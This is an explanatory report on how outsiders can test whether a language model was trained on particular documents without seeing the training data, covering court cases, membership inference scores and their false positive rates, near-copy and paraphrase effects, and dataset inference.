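# Verifying claims about AI training data without disclosing the data

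## What has to be proved, and why the data stays secret

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This training data shapes what the model can do, but the company that assembled it seldom publishes it, even though other people need to know what it contains. Authors want to know whether a company copied their books. A bank that buys a model wants to know whether its training data includes somebody else's proprietary records, and a safety regulator may ask whether the company removed texts on building weapons. Verifying training data means answering such questions with better evidence than the company's word, if possible without making the data public.

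Suppose a publisher says that a company trained a model on its 10,000 news articles. The company trained on about a billion documents, denies that the articles were among them, and will not show the collection to anyone. If the articles are there, they make up one document in every 100,000. In this report, the company is the developer, and whoever has to check the claim is the verifier, which could be a court's expert, a regulator, an auditor or the publisher itself.

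### Downloaded, trained on, retained

"You used our articles" could mean that the developer downloaded and stored the articles, that it trained a model on them, or that the trained model also retained their wording, so that someone could extract the text. Courts have attached different consequences to each.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books into a central library, and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Its engineers then picked subsets of the library for the "data mixes" on which they trained particular models. Anthropic kept books in the library even after deciding never to train on them. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, the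 defence in US copyright law that excuses some copying without permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The US Copyright Office notes in its summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, that the court analysed training and library-building separately. The plaintiffs had proposed one class of claimants for pirated works, whether or not Anthropic had trained on them, and another for works that it had bought, scanned and trained on. Even a perfect proof of what was in the training set would therefore not have settled the claims over the pirated works.

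In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The precedent may be narrow, because the court explicitly said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

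Whether the model retained the works mattered most in Munich, where the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court treated memorisation of the lyrics inside the model as reproduction. The exception for text and data mining covered copying to assemble the training material, but not training the model. The judge in *Bartz*, by contrast, simply assumed that the models held compressed copies of the books, and the authors who sued never alleged that Claude had given any infringing copy to a user.

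Even "in the training set" needs a precise definition, because developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using most of the collection, much of it web pages. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, using example dialogues, human ratings and automatically scored tasks. The publisher's articles could enter pre-training as web pages, mid-training as selected good prose, or post-training as raw material for question-and-answer pairs. If the developer used them only after pre-training, a denial that covers only pre-training would be true but misleading.

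### What an outsider can measure

Without the data, the verifier has only the model's behaviour to go on. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score an article, the verifier feeds in the text and records the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens actually there. Some commercial services return these numbers, others do not. The article's loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

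loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.2, it is 1.61. Training lowers the loss on the training documents, so an unusually low loss on an article suggests that the developer trained on it. It doesn't prove this, because a weather report full of stock phrases has a low loss under any competent model.

To turn the hint into evidence, the verifier needs a cut-off and some idea of how often it gives the wrong answer. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) treat this as a hypothesis test in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They imagine a developer who has collected the article and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The verifier must work out from the finished model whether the article was removed. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test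 tries to overturn, is that it was. The false positive rate is the chance of concluding that the article was used when the developer removed it, and the true positive rate is the chance of concluding this when the developer kept it.

Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 5%. If the developer trained on none of a set of 10,000 articles, the test flags about 100 of them. If the developer trained on all of them, it flags about 500. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, but 500 flags would be strong evidence of training if the 1% rate is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot establish that rate for a commercial model, because it describes how the model would have behaved had the developer trained it without the article, and outsiders cannot train that version.

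They also describe a case in which a model's low loss on a text would wrongly suggest that the developer trained on it. A developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data but leaves in the Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites. The model will still predict the text of the books better than the same text with the hero renamed Leo Osborne. One of the publisher's articles would give the same false signal if many other sites had quoted it.

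### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness

The publisher is making an inclusion claim, that the developer used certain data in training. The developer replies with an exclusion claim, that it did not. Property claims concern the dataset as a whole, for example that the developer had licensed all of it or had filtered out hazardous material. Exclusion claims also come up outside copyright suits. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) mentions organisations that share sensitive data under agreements restricting its use for training, and later want to know whether the other side complied.

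Inclusion is the easy claim to prove when the verifier has access to the data. The verifier searches for the articles, and a single match proves the claim for that article, whatever the other 999,999,999 documents contain. Forgery is also a minor concern, since a developer has little reason to plant evidence against itself.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it proves exclusion only if the verifier searched everything the model learned from. This condition is called completeness. A dishonest developer could delete the 10,000 articles from the copy it shows, and nobody could tell from reading the remaining 999,990,000 documents that any were missing. The developer could also hand over all the pre-training data but not mention a later training stage.

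Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, borrow two terms from information retrieval. Precision means that the developer used the data it disclosed, and recall means that it disclosed all the data it used. They judge recall very difficult to verify when the verifier does not know which documents to test for. Precision becomes the concern when the developer claims to have included certain data, since it might, for example, claim safety examples that it never trained on. A verifier may confirm precision without confirming recall, because evidence that a model learned the declared data does not rule out additional, undeclared data, as Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses*.

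The verifier also can't get around the problem by testing the model. A test with a true positive rate of 5% misses 95 of every 100 articles that the developer did use, so a negative result on one article is almost worthless. Shetty and colleagues point out more generally that failing to detect use is not evidence of non-use, because the usual tests can only reject the hypothesis of non-use. They built a test designed to reject the hypothesis of use instead.

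Many property claims are really exclusion claims. "We licensed everything" means that a collection of a billion documents contains no unlicensed ones. A claim about shares is far easier to check, because a random sample of 1,000 documents gives the licensed proportion to within about three percentage points, however large the collection. But if 10,000 of the billion documents are unlicensed, a random sample of 100,000 will miss all of them 37% of the time. Getting that risk below 1% takes a sample of about 460,000 documents, each of which somebody must trace to a licence. If only one document is unlicensed, the sample would have to cover 99% of the collection to get the risk down to 1%.

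The same limit applies to checks on the training process. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed ways to test a developer's account of its data without repeating the whole training run. They concede that any check that uses so much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a false account that differs from the truth in only a few data points, such as one document in 100,000.

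Even with a complete dataset, the publisher and the developer must agree on what counts as a match, because they could both be honest, apply different rules and reach opposite answers. The strictest rule uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes completely if the file changes at all. The publisher could send 10,000 hashes, and the developer could compare them with the hashes of its own documents. But developers clean their data, and removing even one page number changes the hash. Anthropic, for example, removed headers, footers and page numbers from books before training on them. A looser rule, such as counting shared runs of words, would catch the cleaned copy but miss a paraphrase or a translation. Shen and colleagues call membership in a training set an inherently fuzzy concept.

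### Why developers withhold the data, and what a confidential check can do about it

The simplest arrangement is to show the verifier all the data and trust it to keep it secret. Choi and colleagues assume this arrangement and leave the protection of the data to future work. Developers have several reasons to refuse it. A confidential check, which yields a verdict and reveals nothing else about the data, would remove some of these reasons more fully than others.

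Trade secret law gives developers the reason for withholding data that they can most easily argue in court. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its trade secrets chapter covers business, scientific and technical information of almost any form, including compilations, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also derive "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" to others who could profit from it and who cannot readily discover it by proper means. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divides this test into three findings: the information is actually secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and it has value because it is secret.

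A developer's selection of public web pages might meet that test, even though a single page cannot. The record in *Bartz* described how Anthropic tried more books, fewer books and different books to see which mix gave the better model, and a competitor would pay to know the result. The developer xAI used the trade secret argument against a California disclosure law but failed to win an injunction in March 2026, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic report in *USA* (2026).

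A confidential check addresses this concern well, because the verdict on 10,000 articles reveals almost nothing about the mix of training data. The number of queries does need a limit, since anyone who could keep asking whether a given document is in the set could reconstruct the list of sources. The statute does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret, so a publisher that infers the contents of a training set by querying the finished model can at least argue that it has misappropriated nothing.

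Privacy is another reason to keep the data secret. Data scraped from the web contains names, addresses and accounts of people's illnesses, and letting experts read it exposes those details to more people. A check that doesn't require anyone to read the data avoids this. But it cannot make it lawful to have collected the data in the first place, and nobody can tell from the text whether the people concerned consented.

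Licences can also prevent disclosure. A developer may have bought the right to train on an archive without the right to pass copies to anybody else. A check that moves no copies complies with that restriction, but the verifier will still have to read the contract to find out whether it covers training at all.

Verification without disclosure is better suited to hazardous material. Choi and colleagues give the example of texts on writing cyber-exploits, which an auditor would want to know about. A regulator only needs to know whether the model was trained on such texts. Publishing them, or a list of what a filter removed, would distribute the material that the filter was meant to keep from the model.

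Developers who fear lawsuits have a different problem, because the answer to a question about their data can harm them even if the data stays secret. Shen and colleagues observe that complying with California's disclosure law can increase a developer's risk of litigation, and that some developers may rationally prefer to break that law than face larger claims under copyright or privacy law. Developers can remain reluctant to disclose even after a suit begins. In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes and then clawed it back. Because Anthropic had to prove fair use, the judge held the gaps in the record against it.

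If the developer in the invented case did train on the articles, even a proof that hides every other document would reveal the fact the developer wants to keep secret, that the 10,000 articles are in its training data. Cryptography can't change that, so the developer will take part only if a court or a statute makes refusing worse for it than complying. A developer that left the articles out has good reason to want a confidential check, which would do it little harm and might end the suit. But it has to convince the publisher that the check covers all of its training data.

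## Testing whether one document was used

Membership inference is a test that uses a model's behaviour on a document to judge whether the document was in the training data. Researchers call a document that was in the data a member, and any other document a non-member. A publisher can run the test without seeing the data or getting the developer's cooperation. It needs only the model's token probabilities for an article, which it can compute itself if the developer has released the model.

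### From query to verdict

The verifier feeds the article to the model, turns the recorded probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ into a single score, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score passes the threshold, the verifier concludes that the article was in the training data.

The simplest score is the loss, but easy text such as the weather report full of stock phrases has a low loss anyway. One correction uses zlib, a standard program for compressing files:

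compression-adjusted loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / compressed size in bytes

Stock phrases compress well, so the weather report has a small denominator as well as a small numerator. Its formulaic wording therefore does less to make it look like a member of the training set.

Another score, Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens and looks only at those the model found least likely, often the bottom 20%:

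Min-K% = average of log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest p

Suppose an article has ten tokens. Eight have a probability of 0.5, and two, a surname and a house number, have a probability of 0.01. If training raises the probability of those two to 0.05, the loss falls from 1.48 to 1.15, while Min-20% rises from −4.61 to −3.00. Min-20% is based on the assumption that a model not trained on the article will give a few such tokens low probabilities, and that training will have its clearest effect on those tokens.

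The fourth score brings in a reference model, which was not trained on the article and shows how predictable the article is anyway. If the reference model gives the same tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ, then:

reference ratio = [(log p₁ − log q₁) + (log p₂ − log q₂) + … + (log pₙ − log qₙ)] / n

The log-likelihood ratio is the reference model's loss on a document minus the tested model's loss. Both models have a low loss on the weather report, so its ratio is close to zero. The ideal reference would be the same model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the article. The further the real reference is from that ideal, the more the ratio reflects other differences between the two models.

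Researchers often compare scores by their AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The most thorough tests involve training many reference models, some with the article and some without, and checking which group the tested model's score fits better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well this works on language models. The models had between 10 million and a billion parameters, and each test used 128 of them as references. When the tested model had seen each document once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7,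 at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. For one small model, showing half as many documents twice each raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Nobody outside the developer could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, and cheaper tests would probably do worse.

The verifier still has to set a threshold. To get a false positive rate of 1%, it can score 1,000 documents known not to be in the training data and set the threshold so that only ten of them pass. That rate is right for documents like those 1,000, but whether it is right for the publisher's article depends on how the verifier chose them.

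### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of comparison documents can replace models trained without the article. The false positive rate they want is the share of such models on which the test would wrongly conclude that the article was used, but the verifier can only measure how often the test is wrong about other documents on one model. In their toy example, models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training, while every other unused document always has a loss of 1. A verifier who concludes "used" whenever the loss is below 0.5 will find no false positives among the comparison documents, even though the true false positive rate for the article is 50%.

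The most common substitute for retraining the model is to compare the suspect articles with articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. The model can't have been trained on the newer articles, but they also mention newer events and people, and it may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers can reliably separate the used documents ("members") from the unused ones ("non-members") in published benchmarks without querying the model. The same weakness affects *As If We've Met Before* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports about 90% accuracy in identifying which books Meta's LLaMA 7B was trained on. All its unused books date from 2023 or later, and the used ones are older. A method that had only learned to guess a book's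 age could do well on that test, so the result gives a court little evidence that the method can distinguish used from unused books published in the same year.

A narrower comparison uses texts from just before and just after the cutoff date, which should differ very little. *SoK* (Meeus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tests performed close to guessing on such texts. Zhang and colleagues add that this comparison can only cover articles from a few weeks, and that the official cutoff may be wrong for a particular source. If the developer last collected the publisher's site a year before the cutoff, none of the tested articles were used in training, even though older ones were. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some of its training data may be later than the official cutoff, so the articles assumed to be unused may have been used.

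An author could also compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, which share its subject, date and style. But the final version is usually more polished, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Publication also changes the rest of the web, since other sites quote the article and respond to it. The example of Harry Potter renamed Leo Osborne shows this second problem on its own, because the two versions are equally polished. To calibrate the test properly, the verifier would have to replace Harry's name across the web, adjust everything the books influenced, including the names parents give their babies, and retrain the model.

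### Near copies

Liu, Liu and colleagues have since measured one part of the publishing effect in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026). News agencies syndicate articles, so a developer may leave out the publisher's version of a story but train on a lightly edited version from another site. The researchers further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on news articles 128 times, randomly varying which articles they included. They set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using models trained on neither the tested article nor any near copy. When they tested 200 articles on models trained on near copies but not the article itself, the test flagged 99.7% of them.

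Articles without near copies did not cause this problem, so the threshold itself was sound. In the clean setting, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for a used article as for an unused one. When the data contained near copies, a positive result was equally likely for both, so it gave no evidence about whether the exact article was used.

Removing duplicates did not solve the problem. The researchers deleted copies above 80% similarity and retrained the model, but the less similar copies that remained still caused the test to flag more than 90% of unused articles, at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate was actually 5% made the test nearly useless, because it then detected 17% of the used articles with near copies and none of the used articles without them.

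Paraphrases misled the test far less. When the model had been trained on the same content in almost entirely different words, the test flagged 10% of unused articles instead of the intended 5%. This weakens the Harry Potter example somewhat, because shared wording seems to mislead these tests much more than a shared subject does. But the models in this experiment were trained on each paraphrase only once, and heavier training on paraphrases shifted the scores in another of the researchers' experiments. That may matter for Harry Potter, since the web contains a great many pages about it.

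Liu and colleagues advise verifiers to give no verdict on the exact document unless they can rule out near copies. Verifiers can still report that the developer trained on the article or something very close to it, which the test detected with an AUC of 0.98. That finding may be enough for a publisher complaining that somebody copied its wording, but it does not show whether the developer took the article from behind the publisher's paywall or from a syndication partner that had licensed it.

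Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests that correctly identify a training document often also flag similar documents that were not used. They imagined an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by showing that it flags those similar documents too.

### One document and its matched partner

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to building the comparison that outsiders lack. They used OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the model's training data and code, along with copies of the model saved during training. It trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in mid-training. A number called the seed fixes the order of the data, so the researchers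 could train a model on the same data in the same order.

They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally difficult for the model beforehand. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which one went into the training data. They then repeated the whole mid-training stage, with the chosen documents replacing about 0.2% of the original pieces of data. The reference model came from the institute's own run, which started from the same seed but did not include those documents. Only chance separates members from non-members, so this design avoids the problem with articles from after the cutoff.

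The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model, which the researchers checked by searching all the released training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. They added the chosen document from each pair to the training data once. On average, this raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221 more than that of its partner's tokens, equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 1.02. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training had clearly left a trace. But the difference varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.0309.

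The reference ratio reached an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. Dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its own noise raised the 3.8% to 8.8%. The table shows the results for the plain ratio with weaker references and for the loss with no reference.

| What the verifier compares with | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | The same, with a threshold for each type of document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
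|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported | not reported |
| The public model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 87 |
| A run on the institute's data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 14 |
| The same-seed run without the documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% | 13 |

In the toy example, an article's score depends on the luck of the training run. Luck was only a minor problem in these results. Two of the institute's runs with different seeds gave almost the same scores on text that neither was trained on, and using the differently ordered run as the reference made the test only slightly worse. But the reference was easy to get only because the institute publishes its data. A verifier who had a commercial developer's data could search it for the article instead of running the test.

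Similar documents were a larger problem. Papers from arXiv made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and the model got better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Papers that the researchers had left out gained 0.0421 on average, more than the extra 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the data. A test that only compared the model with a reference would therefore mistake this general improvement for evidence that an unused paper was in the data. The researchers could detect this error only by comparing papers with their matched partners. The same problem applies to the publisher's article if the developer trained on plenty of other journalism.

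This also explains the gain from separate thresholds. When all documents shared one threshold, the unused arXiv papers determined it, and few StackExchange posts could pass. When the researchers gave each type of document its own threshold, the share of members detected rose from 3.8% to 16.5%, and to 31.4% with the noise correction. Most of the gain came from the StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic. With the plain ratio, the test detected 52% of these posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. To use separate thresholds, a verifier needs non-members of each type, and the threshold for a small group is based on only a handful of them.

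Banaei and colleagues also varied the number of copies of a document in the training data. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because the groups with more copies had only about 100 pairs each, so one or two non-members set the threshold. Still, an article that dozens of sites have reposted should be much easier to detect than one that appeared once, although the reposts make it harder to tell which copy the developer used.

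For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. In an exploratory comparison, only about a third of the effect remained when they trained on the source files of papers and tested with text extracted from the PDFs. A publisher that tests the model with its own clean copy of an article may therefore miss much of the effect if the developer trained on a differently formatted copy.

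Later training weakened the evidence but did not erase it. Documents inserted early in mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect, but that peak was higher because the model changes more per step early in this stage. They therefore ended up about as detectable as documents inserted late. The researchers then put both models through the institute's full post-training, which turns a model into a chatbot. A developer would not hide its training data this way, because 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697 and the test caught 4.7% of members.

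The same weak scores add up quickly over a group of documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the researchers had trained on one side of each pair, at a false positive rate of 5%. With only the public model from before mid-training as a reference, reaching the same detection rate took 87 pairs. Both figures assume well-matched non-members. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts instead, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not have corrected this, because the two kinds of text differ systematically.

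These results come from one fairly small model and one stage of its training. Several analyses, including those of separate thresholds, collections and post-training, were not part of the original plan. Each inserted document began at the start of a block of text that the model reads at once, which may have made it easier to detect than documents in an ordinary training run.

### How much a positive result is worth

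Suppose a verifier's test performs as well as the plain reference ratio with a single threshold, flagging 3.8% of the publisher's articles that the developer used and 1% of those it didn't. The chance that a flag is right depends on these rates and on the share of tested articles that the developer used. If the developer used half of 10,000 articles, the test flags 190 of the 5,000 used articles and 50 of the 5,000 unused ones, so a flag is right 79% of the time. If the developer used a tenth, the test flags 38 of the 1,000 used articles and 90 of the 9,000 unused ones, so a flag is right 30% of the time.

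A positive result multiplies the odds that the developer used the article by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 3.8. Even odds become 3.8 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3.8 to 9. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.97, which barely changes them. The publisher and the developer will disagree about the starting odds, because their dispute is about whether the developer used the article. Other evidence, such as server logs showing that the developer's software visited the publisher's site, could change the odds much more than this test can.

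The 52% true positive rate for StackExchange posts would turn odds of 1 to 9 into about 6 to 1. That looks far more persuasive, but it depends even more heavily on the 1% false positive rate. If the actual false positive rate for the plain ratio were 3.8%, a positive result would provide no evidence, and the near-copy experiment produced a much larger error than that. This is why Zhang and colleagues insist on a false positive rate that the accuser can defend. They accept some other evidence, such as random marks planted before publication and long passages that the model reproduces verbatim.

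### Eighteen tests on the same documents

A better score might identify training documents more accurately from the same probabilities. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 published tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It drew documents from pre-training, mid-training and post-training, and chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. It also discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier that used only the documents' words, without querying the model, did no better than guessing at telling members from non-members.

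The compression-adjusted loss, one of the oldest and simplest scores, had the highest AUC, 0.68 averaged over the models and stages. A test that learns from labelled examples of members and non-members matched it, but dropped to 0.61 on types of text it had not learned from. The tests that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. They improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and hardly at all beyond that.

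The better tests were most reliable on collections of maths exercises written or selected for training, with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for everything else. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other pages. An average over many kinds of text can therefore make a test look better than it would be on news articles.

Even 0.68 may overstate how well the compression-adjusted loss detects training documents. The same kind of score reached only 0.517 on the matched pairs of Banaei and colleagues. The two texts in each pair were equally difficult for the model before training, which Shi and colleagues did not require, and a score may partly measure difficulty. But the two results are not directly comparable, because OLMo-Detect also includes larger models and documents that appeared several times in the training data.

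Shi and colleagues then kept the non-members but picked the members at random, matching them only on length. The AUC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the compression-adjusted loss. A verifier therefore can't correct for a poor comparison set by assuming that it makes every test look too good, and a court can't assume that it always favours the accuser.

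The main patterns also held for the newer OLMo 3 and two other families of open models, on the few kinds of text where the researchers could verify the non-members. They could not test a commercial model whose developer keeps its training data secret, because nobody outside the developer could check the answers.

### When the developer rewrites the text

The discussion so far assumes that the developer trained on the text more or less as it found it, but a developer that expects to be tested could paraphrase the articles first. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe this as a contest before a judge who cannot see the training data. A prosecutor submits a text, gets query access to the model and presents a test score as evidence that the developer trained on that text. The accused developer may have rewritten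 its data in any way that keeps the meaning. The judge has to choose a threshold for the score. The researchers argue that the evidence is reliable only if such rewriting doesn't change the score enough to change the verdict.

To see whether it does, they built a tool that has a language model write several paraphrases of each passage and keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They then trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on either the original documents or the paraphrases, and tested it with the original text, as a prosecutor would. The documents came from five sources, including Wikipedia and medical papers.

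The main experiment used a form of further training that takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The average AUC of the tests was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the source, when the model was trained on the original documents, and between 0.56 and 0.60 when it was trained on paraphrases. A harsher version of the paraphrasing tool, which also removed names, numbers, dates and the documents' layout, lowered the average to between 0.52 and 0.55. The reference ratio was the strongest test on the originals, and its performance fell the most. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected between 12% and 20% of the original documents, but only between 3% and 8% after paraphrasing.

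The models answered questions about as well after training on paraphrases as after training on the originals, with average scores of 52.8 and 49.5 from language models acting as judges. Under a strict definition of a match, the developer could truthfully say that it had never trained on the publisher's articles, because it had trained only on rewritten versions of them.

When the researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after paraphrasing, so some evidence remained. The experiment covers only further training, in which the model went through a fairly small collection three times. In ordinary pre-training, a model may see an article once among a billion documents, so the tests have much less signal to detect even without paraphrasing.

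In the paraphrase experiment, as in the near-copy experiment, the tests responded mainly to wording. This protects an honest developer that trained on other people's accounts of the same events, but a dishonest one could try to hide its use of an article by training on a paraphrase. A prosecutor could respond by scoring many paraphrases of the article and combining the results, which Ertan and colleagues suggest but did not try. The false positive rate would have to be measured again for this method, because other newspapers' reports of the same events may also look like paraphrases.

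## Testing whether a whole collection was used

A publisher with 10,000 articles may only need to know whether the developer trained on them as a group. This is easier to test than whether the developer trained on a particular article, because the weak evidence from single articles adds up. Tests that pool evidence this way are called dataset inference.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose that training on an article raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary from one article to the next. Nobody could see such a small shift in a single article. An average over n articles varies much less, because the chance differences partly cancel out. Its typical error is called the standard error:

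standard error = standard deviation / √n

Using a hundred times as many articles makes the standard error ten times smaller. The verifier compares the average for n suspect articles with the average for n articles that the developer did not use, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either average. With 100 articles on each side, it is 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the shift of about 0.1. With 10,000 on each side, it is 0.014, and chance would almost never produce a shift seven times as large as the error.

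Real shifts can be about this small. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put the open model Olmo 3 7B through three stages of post-training on more than 2.5 million examples, and held back comparable examples at each stage. The best of 13 single-document tests had an average AUC of 0.558. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the verifier would need about 290 documents on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it at a 5% false positive rate. But this average covers large differences between stages. The AUC was between 0.60 and 0.76 after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It stayed close to 0.5 after the other two, which leaves little or no shift for pooling to amplify.

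Pooling also amplifies the effect of differences unrelated to training. Suppose the suspect articles are 0.05 standard deviations easier to predict because of their dates or subjects. With 10,000 articles on each side, that difference is 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 5,000 tries, so the verifier would accuse a developer that had used none of the articles.

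### The original test

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, brought this approach to language models. The claimant supplies a suspect set, such as passages from published books, and a held-out set of similar text that the developer cannot have seen. A neutral party then takes these steps:

1. It splits each set into halves A and B.
2. It computes 52 membership scores for every text, including the loss and several versions of Min-K%.
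3. It uses the A halves to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates suspect from held-out texts.
4. It applies that combination to the B halves and compares the two averages.

The result is a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the developer had not used the suspect set. The test uses separate halves because 52 scores will always distinguish two sets of texts to some extent by luck, and only a real difference should reappear in the B halves. It combines the scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. One group of scores had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts.

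The researchers tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, the public collection used to train them. With 1,000 texts from each part, the p-value was 0.01 or lower for all 20. When they compared unused texts with other unused texts, the p-value was never below 0.58. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough to detect that the part had been used.

That record makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is. Maini and colleagues tried six ways of preparing the scores and recommend one of the three that produced no false positives at their threshold of 0.1. The other three each produced at least one. A court would want the parties to agree on how to prepare the scores before anyone sees the results.

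### Held-out text that is slightly different

The Pile includes held-out texts from the same sources as its training texts, but few claimants have such texts. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tested a seemingly easy case. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and further trained a Pythia model on 450. They then compared two sets of posts that the model had not been trained on. In all five versions of the experiment, dataset inference wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on one set, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

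The researchers blame small differences in content between the two groups of posts. Their sampling probably made this worse. They took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from one post share a subject, so 25 of them carry much less information than 25 passages from separate posts. Treating every passage as independent will therefore underestimate the test's error. The publisher should use the number of articles as its sample size, however many passages it takes from each.

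Zhao and colleagues replace the held-out set with synthetic text. They cut the claimant's documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens and train a separate language model on some of them. They give this model the beginning of each remaining sequence, and it generates a new ending. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the synthetic ones as the held-out set. Paraphrases from GPT-4 did not work because a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly from words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

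Even good imitations differ a little from real text, so the researchers train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that the text does not, which suggests that the model was trained on the collection. On 16 parts of the Pile, the test was right every time at a threshold of 0.05. But at the threshold of 0.1 used in the original test, four of the 16 unused collections would have counted as used.

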